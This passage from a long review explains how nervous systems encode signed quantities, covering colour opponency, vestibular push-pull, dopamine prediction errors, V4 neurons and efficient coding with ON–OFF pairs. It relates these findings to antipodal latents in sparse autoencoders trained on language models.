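The abstract of *Cone-Opponent Ganglion Cells in the Primate Fovea Tuned to Non-Cardinal Color Directions* summarizes what measurements of colour appearance imply about the cones. The red–green axis compares M with L + S, and the blue–yellow axis compares L with M + S. The S cones thus contribute to redness as well as blueness. With simple weights that again make grey zero,

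redness = (L + S)/2 − M  and  blueness = (M + S)/2 − L

where negative redness is greenness and negative blueness is yellowness. For the light with more S in the earlier table (2, 2, 5), both values are 1.5, which describes a reddish blue, or violet. For the light with less S (2, 2, −1), both are −1.5, a greenish yellow. The real weights vary between people, and colour appearance is not exactly linear, but the formulas reproduce the direction of the mismatch.

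Hurvich and Jameson's model already had this feature. They computed the red–green signal as α + γ − 2β, where α, β and γ are the amounts of light that the short-, medium- and long-wavelength pigments absorb. Apart from a constant, this is the redness formula above. They had to assume the pigments' sensitivities because nobody had yet measured them in the human retina. They needed the short-wavelength contribution to make violet look reddish.

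In this example, the two sets of axes contain the same information, because each can be computed from the other:

redness = ¾p + ½q  and  blueness = −¾p + ½q

A later stage in the brain could therefore obtain Hering's axes by adding and subtracting the cardinal signals. Russell and Karen De Valois proposed such a stage in the cortex in 1993. Even perfect measurements of p and q in the LGN would not show whether the cortex takes this step.

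### The case against Hering's theory

According to Hering's theory, three opposed pairs are enough to describe how any colour looks, and three innate mechanisms in the brain encode those pairs. Bevil Conway, Saima Malik-Moraleda and Edward Gibson rejected both claims in a 2023 review.

Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson (2022), in *Hering's opponent-colors theory fails a key test in a non-Western culture*, follow the colour signal through the visual system and find no stage that matches the unique hues. The responses of midget ganglion cells and V1 neurons reflect comparisons between cones. Cells in a later area, V4, at first appeared to favour the unique hues, but further work found that they cover colours fairly uniformly, with a slight bias towards warm ones. One study of electrical brain responses found that a peak came slightly earlier for unique hues, but Conway and colleagues point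 out that its participants spoke English, so learned colour names could account for the difference.

The behavioural evidence is also mixed. People's choices of a unique hue vary as much as their choices of intermediate hues. In an experiment by Jenny Bosten and Alice Boehm, people described colours as proportions of teal, purple, orange and lime as reliably as they did with red, green, yellow and blue. This suggests that people's ability to break colours down into Hering's four is not evidence that the brain breaks them down that way.

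Hue cancellation has the same problem. An observer told to remove all redness and greenness from a light will end up with a light that has neither, so the result cannot show that red and green are more basic than some other pair. *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments* tested the task on artificial networks. With the classical cancelling lights, even a network that passed on its three receptor signals without recombining them produced opponent curves that looked human. Other lights gave different curves. The shape of the curves therefore depended on the lights and the receptors, not on how the network represented colour internally.

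Conway and colleagues tested the unique hues without relying on Western schooling by working with the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon whose language has no agreed word for yellow. They showed 58 Tsimane' speakers and 21 English speakers 30 colour chips, ranging from red through orange, yellow and brown to green, and asked each person to pick the chip that was neither red nor green. Nearly all the English speakers chose from a few yellow chips, while the Tsimane' speakers' choices were spread over much more of the range. Tsimane' speakers who also spoke Spanish, which has a word for yellow, chose much like those who did not, so knowing the word made no detectable difference.

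This is good evidence that people do not automatically treat yellow as the colour between red and green, but weaker evidence about the visual system. Nine of the 40 Tsimane' participants with the relevant data chose a chip that they had earlier called red or green, so some may have understood the task differently, although the groups still differed when the researchers excluded those nine. The Tsimane' words for red and green also cover a wider range of chips than the English ones, and a person could have a precise neutral point on a red–green axis without being able to find it from those words.

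In the 2023 review, the three researchers suggested that different pressures shaped the two sets of axes. The retina's comparisons between cones encode wavelength efficiently while preserving fine spatial detail, and people's colour categories reflect what they need to do with colours.

### Defences and later findings

Some of the disagreement comes from grouping several claims under Hering's name. Conway and colleagues accept that colour mechanisms are opponent but deny that they have to oppose red to green and yellow to blue.

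Delwin Lindsey, Angela Brown and Ryan Lange had earlier found more support for Hering. They asked Somali and English speakers to find yellow samples that contained no red or green, and the two groups made similar choices. Conway and colleagues object that the word "yellow" in the instructions told participants which colour to look for. This is a fair objection to using the experiment to test whether yellow is special, but the similar choices still suggest that both groups could recognize a yellow without red or green.

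Other defenders rely on how colours look. *Cone Photoreceptor Sensitivities and Unique Hue Chromatic Responses* argues for a physiological basis for the unique hues and stresses that they are indivisible, since unique red can only be described as red, whereas orange can be described as yellow-red. *From pictures to reality* holds that hue cancellation and the opponent cells of the LGN confirmed the theory, and points out that widely used colour spaces such as CIELAB are based wholly or partly on the opponent model. The success of those spaces supports using signed colour axes but is little evidence for where the axes should point, because rotating them leaves the distances between colours unchanged.

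Rezeanu and colleagues offer a more specific defence of Hering's hues. They propose that a small group of midget cells receives S-cone signals through a type of horizontal cell (a cell that carries signals sideways in the retina), and that these midget cells produce all four hues. Each would combine a signal from an L or M cone with an S-cone signal of the opposite sign, so it would ignore black and white and respond only to colour. This would give the hues a dedicated circuit, but it abandons the usual assumption that ordinary L−M cells produce red and green.

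Researchers have since found candidate cells. *Cone-Opponent Ganglion Cells in the Primate Fovea Tuned to Non-Cardinal Color Directions* reports that some ganglion cells in living macaques compared M with L + S and others compared L with M + S, the combinations that colour appearance seems to require. The team used adaptive optics, which corrects for blur caused by the eye itself, according to the University of Rochester's *Are these newly found rare cells a missing link in color perception?* The team suspected that these were midget cells but said that confirming it would take anatomical experiments, the eye-care publication Eyes On Eyecare (2024) reported. The discovery weakens the argument that no cells in the retina have suitable inputs. To show that these cells produce the experience of hue, researchers would have to activate or silence them and find that colours looked different.

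*The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages* compares the hues people saw with the predictions of several models, including one based on Hering's opposites, and attributes afterimages to adaptation in the cones. Hurvich and Jameson had instead explained the greenish image that remains after staring at red as a rebound of the green process. Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, describe the neural mechanisms of colour appearance as not fully understood.

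### The same cells as detectors of light and dark

Rezeanu and colleagues argue that most L−M cells mainly let people see black and white, so the name "red–green" may be wrong for them. Midget cells make up at least 80 per cent of the ganglion cells in the fovea, the central part of the retina, and no other type is dense enough to account for the sharpness of human vision.

They simulated the responses of L-centre and M-centre cells to edges between neighbouring pixels in digital images and rectified the results. The responses of the two types of ON cell had a correlation of 0.90 for edges between seven colours and 0.99 for more than five million edges from a photograph. The correlations for OFF cells were similar. A brain that grouped cells by how often they fire together would therefore combine L-centre and M-centre ON cells into a signal for white, and the corresponding OFF cells into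 a signal for black. Subtracting the responses of one ON type from those of the other would still recover some colour, because the two are not perfectly correlated. Rezeanu and colleagues reply that nobody has explained how the cortex could distinguish L-centre cells from M-centre cells.

Experiments with people fit their proposal. When researchers stimulated single cones with tiny flashes, most cones produced a sensation of white, and only a small subset consistently produced a hue. In another experiment, people could detect red and green stripes at up to 28–30 cycles per degree but could see their colours only up to 10–12 cycles per degree. Finer stripes looked the same as stripes that differed only in brightness. The visual system was using the difference between L and M cones to find edges without producing an experience of red or green.

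Some opponent signals may not contribute to conscious vision. Patterson (2020), in *Form and Function of S-cone Opponent Circuits in the Primate Retina*, notes that many ganglion cells use colour information for functions other than forming an image. The colour names remain in use even so; *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices*, for example, labels the cardinal directions red–green and blue–yellow.

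Paired cells can therefore encode a real signed quantity that differs from the one their usual name suggests. L−M has a zero, two directions and cells for each direction, but it is not the axis of perceived red and green. The two axes are easy to confuse because obvious examples, such as a ripe tomato and a green leaf, fall on opposite sides of both. Violet distinguishes them, because raising S alone makes a grey patch look reddish without changing L−M. A researcher who finds an antipodal pair in a language model and names it from the texts that activate each latent most strongly is also relying on obvious examples, which may not distinguish the proposed concept from a related one. To find out what the axis means, the researcher also needs cases in which the proposed concept changes and a closely related quantity does not.

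## Single neurons that signal both directions around a resting rate

The retina and the colour system use pairs of cells to represent signed quantities, but one neuron can represent both signs if it fires steadily at rest. It speeds up for one direction of change and slows down for the other. If r₀ is the resting rate and each unit of x adds k spikes per second, the firing rate is

r = max(r₀ + kx, 0)

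The rectifier now matters only when x falls below −r₀/k. With k = 1, a neuron that rests at 100 spikes per second can follow x down to −100, while one that rests at 4 can follow it only to −4. The upward range ends at the cell's maximum firing rate and is usually much longer than the downward range.

### The balance nerves of the two ears

Each inner ear has three semicircular canals, set at right angles, that detect rotation of the head. When fluid moves in the canals, hair cells change the firing rate of nerve fibres called vestibular afferents. *Restoring vestibular function during natural self-motion* (Wiboonsaksakul, Leavitt Brown and Cullen, 2024) gives a resting rate of about 100 spikes per second for these fibres in macaques. Rotation one way raises the rate and rotation the other way lowers it, so a single fibre signals both directions. Recordings from 119 canal afferents in *Neural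 substrates, dynamics and thresholds of galvanic vestibular stimulation* gave mean resting rates of 111 spikes per second for fibres that fire at regular intervals and 96 for irregular ones.

The two ears also form an opposed pair. A turn to the right raises the firing rate in the right ear's nerve and lowers it in the left ear's. *Why acute unilateral vestibular midbrain lesions rarely manifest with rotational vertigo* calls this arrangement push-pull. In the invented numbers below, both nerves rest at 100, and x is the change in rate a turn would cause if rates could fall below zero.

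| Turn (right is positive) | Right nerve | Left nerve | Right − left |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| x = 40 | 140 | 60 | 80 |
| x = −40 | 60 | 140 | −80 |
| x = 150 | 250 | 0 | 250 |

In the first three rows, each nerve carries the whole signal and the two rates sum to 200, whereas the sum of a rectified pair gives the size of x. In the last row, the left nerve is silent because the turn would require a rate of −50. It cannot distinguish this turn from any faster one, but the right nerve still can. The two nerves therefore carry copies of one signal during slow turns and work more like an ON–OFF pair during fast ones.

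Wiboonsaksakul and colleagues point out that natural head movements are often fast enough to silence the afferent nerve fibres or drive them to their maximum rate, which earlier experiments with gentler movements had missed. Exciting a horizontal canal therefore has a stronger effect than inhibiting it, an imbalance clinicians call Ewald's second law. According to *Horizontal head-shaking test*, the inhibitory response saturates quickly, so the excited ear dominates the reflex that keeps the eyes steady. Part of the asymmetry arises in the nerve fibres. In toadfish experiments described in *Semicircular canal biomechanics in health and disease*, researchers simultaneously measured the firing of single fibres and the movement of the cupula, the flap that the fluid pushes. Some fibres followed the flap closely in both directions. Others responded much more strongly to excitation, or fell silent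 during inhibition, although the flap's movement had no such asymmetry.

The brainstem combines the two nerves' signals in a way that resembles the push-pull wiring of simple cells. *The Video Head Impulse Test* describes how this works during a turn to the left. The left nerve excites neurons in the left vestibular nucleus, the first relay in the brainstem. The right nerve fires more slowly, so neurons in the right nucleus also fire less and inhibit the left nucleus less. The left neurons therefore receive more excitation and less inhibition.

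The brainstem also uses this comparison to detect that the head is still, which it registers when the two rates are equal. If disease silences the left nerve, the brainstem receives 0 spikes per second from the left and 100 from the right while the head is still. A real turn to the right produces the same kind of imbalance, so the eyes drift left to compensate. Losing one channel of a perfectly rectified pair would have no effect at x = 0, because both channels would already be silent.

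Patients with vestibular implants show that the brain can learn to treat a new baseline rate as zero. Surgeons usually fit the implant in only one ear, and it represents both directions of head movement by raising and lowering its pulse rate around a baseline of about 100 to 150 pulses per second. Switching on the baseline creates an imbalance at first. Wiboonsaksakul and colleagues report that patients adapt in about half an hour and rhesus monkeys in about three hours. The implant begins to signal head movements only after this adaptation.

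### Dopamine neurons and worse-than-expected rewards

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain also change their firing in both directions, but they rest at only 3 to 5 spikes per second. Most of them signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it predicted. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes how a reward better than predicted produces a burst, usually within 100 milliseconds and lasting less than 200. A fully predicted reward produces no response, and one worse than predicted lowers the firing rate. A positive error can triple the rate, but a negative one can lower it by at most 3 to 5 spikes per second.

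In 2005 Hannah Bayer and Paul Glimcher tested how well the firing rate tracks the size of the error. The monkeys in their study learned by trial and error when to move their eyes to earn juice. The neurons' firing matched the difference between the current reward and a weighted average of earlier ones, but only when the outcome was better than expected. When it was worse, the firing rate carried little information about how much worse.

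A dopamine neuron firing at 4 spikes per second produces an average of 0.8 spikes in 200 milliseconds, while a vestibular afferent firing at 100 spikes per second produces 20. If the spikes came at random, the dopamine neuron would be silent in about 45 per cent of 200-millisecond windows even when nothing had happened. Counting its spikes over so short a time therefore can't distinguish a small disappointment from a large one, and often can't detect either.

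The length of the pause carries some of the missing information. In 2007 Bayer, Brian Lau and Glimcher found that larger negative errors went with longer pauses, and that bursts and pauses together covered the whole range of errors, though not linearly. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* likewise recommends measuring the full period of reduced firing.

*Updating dopamine reward signals* gives two other reasons to consider the pause a strong signal. A complete stop in firing can be more noticeable than a large increase, just as switching off the only lamp in a dim hall is more noticeable than making it three times as bright. The more important reason is that nearly all dopamine neurons pause together. A hundred neurons that each fire at random at 4 spikes per second produce about 80 spikes in 200 milliseconds, so a cell that receives input from all of them could easily detect a shared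 silence. This may help explain why a pause is an effective signal in dopamine neurons, while a local drop in OFF activity was of so little use to Schiller's monkeys, since a small bright spot slows only the OFF cells near it.

Some models include the asymmetry explicitly. To compare a learning model with recordings from rats, *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* uses a baseline of 3 spikes per second and multiplies positive errors by 5 but negative ones by 2. An error of 1.5 then raises the rate to 10.5, while an error of −1.5 lowers it to zero. The researchers chose these values by hand to match the neurons, so the values illustrate the imbalance but don't measure it precisely.

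### The habenula and serotonin as opposite signals

Other cells fire faster when things go badly. In 2007 Masayuki Matsumoto and Okihide Hikosaka recorded from the lateral habenula, a small structure above the midbrain, while monkeys moved their eyes to targets that predicted either a reward or none. Habenula neurons became more active for the target that predicted no reward and less active for the one that predicted a reward. Dopamine neurons did the reverse. The habenula responded first on unrewarded trials, and stimulating it with a weak current inhibited the dopamine neurons.

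The habenula therefore seems to be one source of the dopamine pause. It comes before the dopamine neurons in the chain and passes on its signal with the sign reversed, unlike an OFF cell in the retina, which works alongside its ON partner. Subtracting habenula activity from dopamine activity would partly count the same signal twice. Recording both would be useful, though, because habenula activity can still reflect how bad an outcome was after the dopamine neurons have gone silent.

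Serotonin is a better candidate for a signal that runs parallel to dopamine. In 2024, Daniel Cardozo Pinto, Robert Malenka and colleagues recorded both signals together in the nucleus accumbens of mice, an area important for learning from reward. Rewards raised dopamine and lowered serotonin. Using light to weaken either response slightly impaired learning, and weakening both severely impaired it. Producing both responses artificially reinforced behaviour more strongly than producing either alone. These manipulations are good evidence that the brain uses the two signals in opposition, which recordings alone could not have shown. They do not establish that serotonin encodes the negative half of prediction error, because serotonin would also have to rise in proportion to how disappointing an outcome is.

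### Cortical neurons with two preferred features

In all these cases, the two directions have related meanings, such as left and right or better and worse. Many neurons in the visual cortex also fire above and below a resting rate, but the images that excite them need not be opposites of those that suppress them.

For *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, using two macaques for each area. V4 cells respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture. In each session, the animal saw 7,500 to 15,000 different images for 120 milliseconds each. That is too few images to find the one that suppresses a neuron most, so the team trained "digital twins", neural networks that predict how a recorded neuron will respond to a new image. A twin takes visual features from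 a network trained to classify images and combines them with weights fitted to one neuron. The team kept the twins whose predictions correlated above 0.4 with the neuron's average responses to images left out of training. That left 443 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4.

To find the extremes, they ranked 1.2 million photographs by predicted response, and also adjusted the pixels of random noise step by step to push the prediction as high or as low as possible. The most exciting images for V1 neurons contained edges and gratings, while those for V4 neurons contained curves, textures and colour combinations. The most suppressive images had just as much structure. For a given neuron, they resembled one another more than random images did, as measured by DreamSim, a model trained on human judgements of similarity. Classical models of V1 cells do not predict this result. A simulated simple cell responded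 least to its preferred pattern with the light and dark stripes shifted, and the images that drove a simulated complex cell least had nothing in common.

The search for suppressive features covered only "non-sparse" neurons, whose responses were spread around the resting rate rather than concentrated in rare strong bursts. Judging by the sample sizes, these made up about 71 per cent of the well-modelled neurons in V1 (315 of 443) and 82 per cent in V4 (168 of 205). All 168 V4 neurons had a coherent set of exciting images and another of suppressive ones. In V1, 293 of the 315 passed the test for exciting images and 281 passed it for suppressive ones. The 71 and 82 per cent figures depend on where the researchers set the cutoff, because sparseness varied continuously. The V4 figure also leaves out nearly half of the neurons recorded there.

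Karantzas and colleagues examined responses between the extremes by scoring about 200,000 computer-generated scenes on their similarity to a neuron's most exciting image and to its most suppressive one. For many non-sparse V4 neurons, the predicted response rose smoothly as scenes became more like the exciting image and less like the suppressive one. A linear fit to the two scores explained 23 per cent of the variation on average for non-sparse neurons and 13 per cent for sparse ones. It explained only 4 per cent when random images replaced both extremes, and replacing just one also made the fit worse, so both features affect the response. The evidence for a single axis is weaker, because most of the variation remains unexplained and a linear fit to two scores always produces one direction of steepest change.

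The same mixture of sparse and non-sparse neurons appeared in eight mice, in V1 and two neighbouring areas, and the non-sparse neurons again had coherent images at both extremes.

Reviewers for the journal eLife were impressed by *Dual-feature selectivity* but had reservations. One wrote that the many poorly modelled V4 neurons could cast doubt on the V4 results, and that matching the images' overall contrast could not rule out effects of contrast. The reviewer also noted that nobody had checked the twins' predictions for most of the huge image set, and that the new axes remained unclear. Because tuned suppression was already known, the reviewer added, the term "dual-feature selectivity" might not be a major advance. The team softened its claim about contrast and explained that V4 neurons are harder to model, but added no new analyses. The reviewer accepted the revision, and eLife's editorial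 assessment called the evidence compelling.

A separate experiment addresses part of the objection about untested predictions. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) used models of V4 neurons to choose, from a set of 500,000 photographs, images predicted to excite or suppress the neurons, then showed them to a macaque in a later recording session. Compared with a typical neuron's responses to random images, its response to the suppressive images was near the 5th percentile and its response to the exciting ones was near the 98th. The suppressive images did more than fail to excite the cell, since they lowered its firing below the level for a blank grey screen.

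Gondur and colleagues also tested whether a neuron's exciting and suppressive features are related. If they were opposites, neurons that shared an exciting feature should also share a suppressive one, as simulated V1 cells tuned to perpendicular edges did. In 219 model V4 neurons, the overlap was hardly greater than after shuffling the features among neurons. Karantzas and colleagues likewise saw no consistent opposition, although they had not yet measured the relationship. A V4 neuron might be excited by a curved outline and suppressed by a dotted texture, much as a language model could represent contracts and recipes in opposite directions along one line. The neuron's firing can rise above or fall below its resting rate, but "less curved" would poorly describe what lowers it.

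Other neurons can help resolve the ambiguity. In Karantzas and colleagues' data, the images that suppressed one neuron often excited others, including neurons in another monkey. A later brain area could therefore identify a dotted texture from the cells the texture excites, even if one cell represents it only by firing less.

### Conditions that favour each arrangement

In the visual cortex, a neuron's resting rate roughly indicates whether it signals in both directions or only one. A neuron that hardly fires at rest can do little except fire faster, and Karantzas and colleagues found that neurons with higher resting rates had less sparse responses. A high resting rate uses more spikes, but it can reduce the number of neurons needed. When Gondur and colleagues trained a network to recognize objects from the responses of model V4 neurons, the network needed about 2.5 times as many neurons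 if it could use only the upper part of each neuron's range.

The best coding scheme also depends on the task. A high resting rate suits the reflex that steadies the eyes, which has to follow small head movements in both directions, because a nerve that is already firing can respond without first crossing a threshold. A low resting rate is better suited to a signal that is usually zero, such as reward prediction error when an animal's predictions are good. Separate channels for increases and decreases are most useful when both are equally important and a drop in firing would be too small or too slow to detect.

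An experiment has to cover the full range of a signal to show how neurons represent it. Someone who recorded the balance nerves only during slow head turns would conclude that each ear carries the whole signal, and would miss that the brain needs both ears for fast ones.

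## Theory: why a signal is split, and what else produces opposite directions

A neuron that signals both directions of change around a resting rate has to fire even when the signal is zero, whereas two rectified neurons that each signal one direction can stay almost silent. Theories of efficient coding describe how a nervous system could transmit the most information with a given amount of energy, and they use this difference to explain why so many senses have ON and OFF cells. Most of the constraints in these theories do not apply to a language model. Opposite directions can still arise there, because a network can save space by storing two unrelated features along one line.

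### The cost of a raised baseline

Suppose a signal x has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and a neuron's firing rate changes by one spike per second for each unit of x. To track x down to −3σ, the neuron needs a resting rate of 3σ spikes per second. Increases and decreases cancel on average, so its mean rate is also about 3σ.

In a rectified pair, one neuron fires at f₊ and the other at f₋. Their combined mean rate is the mean size of x:

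E[f₊ + f₋] = E|x| = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

For σ = 10, the single neuron averages 30 spikes per second, while the pair averages 8 in total. The single neuron also has to reach 60 spikes per second to cover x = 3σ, but each neuron in the pair only has to reach 30. If the paired neurons can reach 60, the pair can double its response to each unit of x and still average only 16 spikes per second in total.

The saving is larger when the signal is usually near zero but occasionally far from it. In the table, the Laplace distribution has the same standard deviation as the Gaussian but a sharper peak and longer tails. Its baseline is set to cut off the same share of values as the Gaussian's, about 1 in 740.

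| Signal | Mean rate, one neuron with a baseline | Mean rate, rectified pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3σ | 0.80σ | 3.8 |
| Laplace | 4.2σ | 0.71σ | 5.9 |
| 0 on 98% of occasions, +1 on 1%, −1 on 1% | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |

This calculation compares two neurons with one, though, and a second neuron might be just as useful if it responded in the same direction as the first. It also leaves out noise.

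### An ON–OFF pair compared with two ON cells

Gjorgjieva, Sompolinsky and Meister (2014), in *Benefits of pathway splitting in sensory coding*, made a fairer comparison, between an ON–OFF pair and two ON cells. In their simplest model, a cell never fires on one side of its threshold and fires at its maximum rate on the other. On the firing side, the number of spikes in a short time window follows a Poisson distribution, so the cell sometimes produces none by chance. If it produces R spikes on average, the probability of producing none is q = e^(−R), or 37 per cent for R = 1.

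The researchers measured performance by mutual information, which is how much seeing the spikes reduces uncertainty about the stimulus on average. For each pair, they chose the thresholds that maximized it. When R is large, noise hardly matters, and the best thresholds divide the stimuli into three equally common groups.

| Stimulus | ON–OFF pair | Two ON cells |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | OFF cell fires | neither fires |
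| Middle third | neither fires | low-threshold cell fires |
| Highest third | ON cell fires | both fire |
| Average number of cells firing | 2/3 | 1 |

Either pair identifies which third the stimulus falls in, giving log₂3, or about 1.58, bits of information. The two ON cells use 50 per cent more spikes because the low-threshold cell has to fire for two-thirds of all stimuli.

When the researchers limited each cell's maximum firing rate, the two arrangements transmitted the same amount of information at every level of noise. In 2014 they had no intuitive explanation for this. When they limited the average rate instead, the ON–OFF pair transmitted up to 15 per cent more information.

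The advantage was larger when the model used response curves measured in real ganglion cells. At those cells' average firing rates, the ON–OFF pair transmitted 1.3 times as much information as two ON cells for the salamander and 1.4 times as much for the macaque. This version also matched the retina better. When only the maximum firing rate was limited, model salamander cells fired at 12 to 32 spikes per second, while real ones average 1.1. Limiting the average rate moved the model's thresholds out to 2.0 standard deviations, the value found in real cells. This is some evidence that the retina is organized to use few spikes. In *Efficient Neural Codes under Metabolic Constraints*, Wang, Wei and colleagues also suggest that limits on energy use could explain why early vision relies so heavily on ON and OFF cells.

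An ON–OFF pair has the largest advantage over two ON cells when events are rare. Suppose the stimulus is usually 0 and occasionally +1 or −1. Two ON cells can signal −1 only if one of them fires at 0 and stops at −1, which means that cell must fire nearly all the time. If the average firing rate is too low for that, they can at best signal only +1, which loses half the information. When +1 and −1 each occurred 1 per cent of the time, the ON–OFF pair transmitted twice as much information as two ON cells over a roughly hundredfold range of average firing rates.

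An ON–OFF pair transmits the most information per spike, but another pair can carry more information in total. An ON cell and a cell that fires at both extremes, like an idealized complex cell, can together divide the stimuli into four groups, which gives up to 2 bits but needs more spikes.

### Populations of many cells

In a later paper, Gjorgjieva, Meister and Sompolinsky (2019), in *Functional diversity among sensory neurons from efficient coding principles*, proved that the tie holds for any number of cells. Imagine looking at some of the ON cells first. If one of them has fired, the stimulus is in its range, and the remaining cells add no information. If none has fired, the remaining cells do add information, and the most they can add is the same whether they are ON or OFF, provided that their thresholds are set accordingly. Every mixture of N cells therefore has the same maximum:

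I = log₂(1 + N e^(−H)),  where  H = −[(1 − q) ln(1 − q) + q ln q] / (1 − q)

For R = 1, H is about 1.04. Two cells then transmit at most 0.77 bits and six cells at most 1.64 bits, compared with 1.58 and 2.81 bits without noise. The proof assumes that all the ON thresholds lie above all the OFF thresholds. Simulations of up to ten cells supported this assumption, but the researchers have no general proof of it.

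The mixtures do differ in how many spikes they use. In a large population in which a share α of the cells are OFF cells, the mean spike count per cell is

r(α) = R[α² + (1 − α)²] / 2

The ON thresholds are evenly spaced over the top 1 − α of the stimuli, so an average ON cell fires for half of that share. Likewise, the OFF thresholds are evenly spaced over the bottom α, so an average OFF cell fires for half of that share. An all-ON population averages R/2 spikes per cell, and an equal mixture averages R/4. A population with one quarter OFF cells gets most of this reduction, averaging 0.31R.

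Mutual information measures what an ideal observer could learn from the spikes, but a downstream cell may have to use a simpler method. The researchers therefore also measured the mean squared error of a linear decoder, which estimates the stimulus by adding a constant to a fixed weighted sum of the spike counts. Without noise, the mix of ON and OFF cells again makes no difference. An OFF cell fires exactly when an ON cell with the same threshold would be silent, so replacing one with the other and reversing its weight changes the sum only by a constant.

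The mixture of ON and OFF cells matters a great deal when there is noise, because each cell adds random error whenever it fires. If the thresholds of an all-ON population covered the whole range, a stimulus near the middle would make about half the cells fire and add error. The best all-ON arrangement has higher thresholds, but then no cell responds to a large range of low stimuli. In calculations for 100 cells and a Laplace-distributed stimulus, an equal mixture was best, and nearby mixtures did almost as well. In the 2014 paper's two-cell comparison, to match the best accuracy considered, two ON cells needed about 4 times as many spikes as an ON–OFF pair for a Gaussian stimulus and 10 times as many for a Laplace one.

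An animal should have equal numbers of ON and OFF cells if the measure is information per spike, but more cells on the side where the stimuli spread further if the measure is linear decoding. For linear decoding, the best share of OFF cells was 66 per cent when the negative side of the distribution was twice as wide as the positive side, and 75 per cent when it was four times as wide.

The actual numbers of ON and OFF cells vary between the senses. The fly's motion pathway has one type of cell for ON signals (L1) and two for OFF signals (L2 and L3). This fits linear decoding, because light intensities in natural scenes are skewed towards dark values. The monkey's primary touch cortex has more ON cells than OFF cells. Gjorgjieva and colleagues conclude that information per spike may not be what shaped these systems. They also point out that their theory covers cells that encode the same variable,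 while neighbouring ganglion cells of one type respond to light from different places. The theory therefore cannot directly explain the unequal numbers of ON and OFF cells in the vertebrate retina.

### How noise changes the best code

A mixture of ON and OFF cells saves fewer spikes as noise increases. With little noise, each cell has its own threshold, and the ON cells with the lowest thresholds in an all-ON population fire most of the time. When the noise is so strong that the whole population produces far less than one spike per window, the best code is redundant, with all the ON cells sharing one threshold and all the OFF cells sharing another. Each cell, ON or OFF, then fires for 1/e (37 per cent) of the stimuli, so a mixture no longer saves spikes. The advantage in linear decoding, by contrast, appears only when there is noise.

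Noise can also enter before the signal splits, for example in the photoreceptors, so both cells receive it. According to the 2014 paper, this raises the ON–OFF pair's advantage to as much as 34 per cent more information at the same average rate. The advantage is greatest when the noise is about as strong as the signal. The best thresholds also move outwards, because a large deviation is less likely to be noise.

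Brinkman, Weber and colleagues (2016), in *How Do Efficient Coding Strategies Depend on Origins of Noise in Neural Circuits?*, examined how the location of the noise affects the best response curve for a single cell with a limited output range. Noise before the rectifying stage made the best curve shallower, and noise after it made the curve steeper. In both cases the curve stayed centred on the most common stimuli, which therefore produced a medium response. Noise that grew with the response instead shifted the curve so that common stimuli produced little or no activity, the level at which the noise was lowest.

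The case for staying silent near zero therefore depends partly on the kind of noise. Many models assume Poisson noise in the spikes, but Brinkman and colleagues cite experiments in which spike generation was almost deterministic, so most of the variability must come from earlier stages. One possible source is neurotransmitter release at synapses, which seems to follow Poisson statistics in the retina.

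Splitting also has benefits unrelated to efficiency. A moving object brightens the scene at one edge and darkens it at the other, and if both changes arrive as bursts of spikes, the brain can use the same kind of motion circuit for each. Some retinas also depart from the efficient arrangement. *Birds multiplex spectral and temporal visual information via retinal On- and Off-channels* describes a chick retina in which many channels respond to both increases and decreases. The chick's pure OFF channels are fast and carry no colour information, while its pure ON channels are slow and do carry it. The paper notes that balanced ON and OFF channels emerge in computer models of the retina that learn to capture as much information as possible from natural scenes. It suggests that chicks differ partly because colour vision benefits from combining the two signals.

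### Which of these pressures exist in a language model

| Condition | Retina | Language model | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs cannot be negative | roughly true of firing rates | true of ReLU neurons, but not of gated neurons or the residual stream | true of all latents |
| Activity has a cost | yes | no | yes, through a penalty or a cap |
| Random noise grows with activity | yes | no | no |

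The efficient-coding argument gives no reason to expect a language model to split a signed quantity. A raised baseline adds no computing time, because multiplying by a large activation takes as long as multiplying by a small one. Ordinary training does not penalize large activations either. A ReLU neuron that receives x + 3σ passes nearly all values on unchanged, and a bias in the next layer can subtract the 3σ. Gated neurons and the residual stream do not need the baseline, since they can carry negative values directly.

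However, some computations give a model a reason to split a signed quantity x. A single ReLU neuron cannot compute the size of x, but two can, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A model would also need separate rectified neurons if later steps depended on the two signs in different ways, for instance if it had to give a warning for hostile reviews and do nothing for favourable ones. The neurons would then read opposite directions because the model uses each sign separately.

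An SAE reintroduces the pressure to split signals, which the language model lacks. Its training objective comes from sparse coding, which began as a model of simple cells in the visual cortex and originally allowed negative firing rates. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* (Lian, Grayden and colleagues, 2019) required the rates to be non-negative and gave the network separate ON and OFF inputs, so the network did not discover that split itself. After training on natural images, it had learned push-pull connections that combined the two inputs into a signed response.

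The most common penalty in early SAEs, called L1, is proportional to the sum of the activations. At λ per unit of activation, a single latent that encodes x with a baseline of 3σ incurs an average penalty of 3σλ, while a rectified pair incurs 0.8σλ. These figures match those for the two neurons, with the L1 penalty in place of the penalty on spikes.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured how much this penalty reduces activations. Bal trained SAEs on a small artificial network, then kept the same latents active on each input but readjusted their strengths to give the best reconstruction. In the SAE with an L1 penalty, the activations rose by an average of 22.5 per cent. In a TopK SAE, which limits the number of active latents but not their strength, they hardly changed on average.

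A TopK SAE therefore gains less from splitting some quantities. If x is almost never exactly zero, it takes up one of the K places on nearly every token, whether the SAE uses a single latent with a raised baseline or a rectified pair in which one member or the other is active. Splitting saves a place only on tokens where x is zero, when both members of the pair can be inactive. In an SAE trained with an L1 penalty, the penalty on a baseline is enough to explain an antipodal pair, but in a TopK SAE, avoiding a baseline explains the pair only if the quantity is often zero.

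### Two unrelated features on one line

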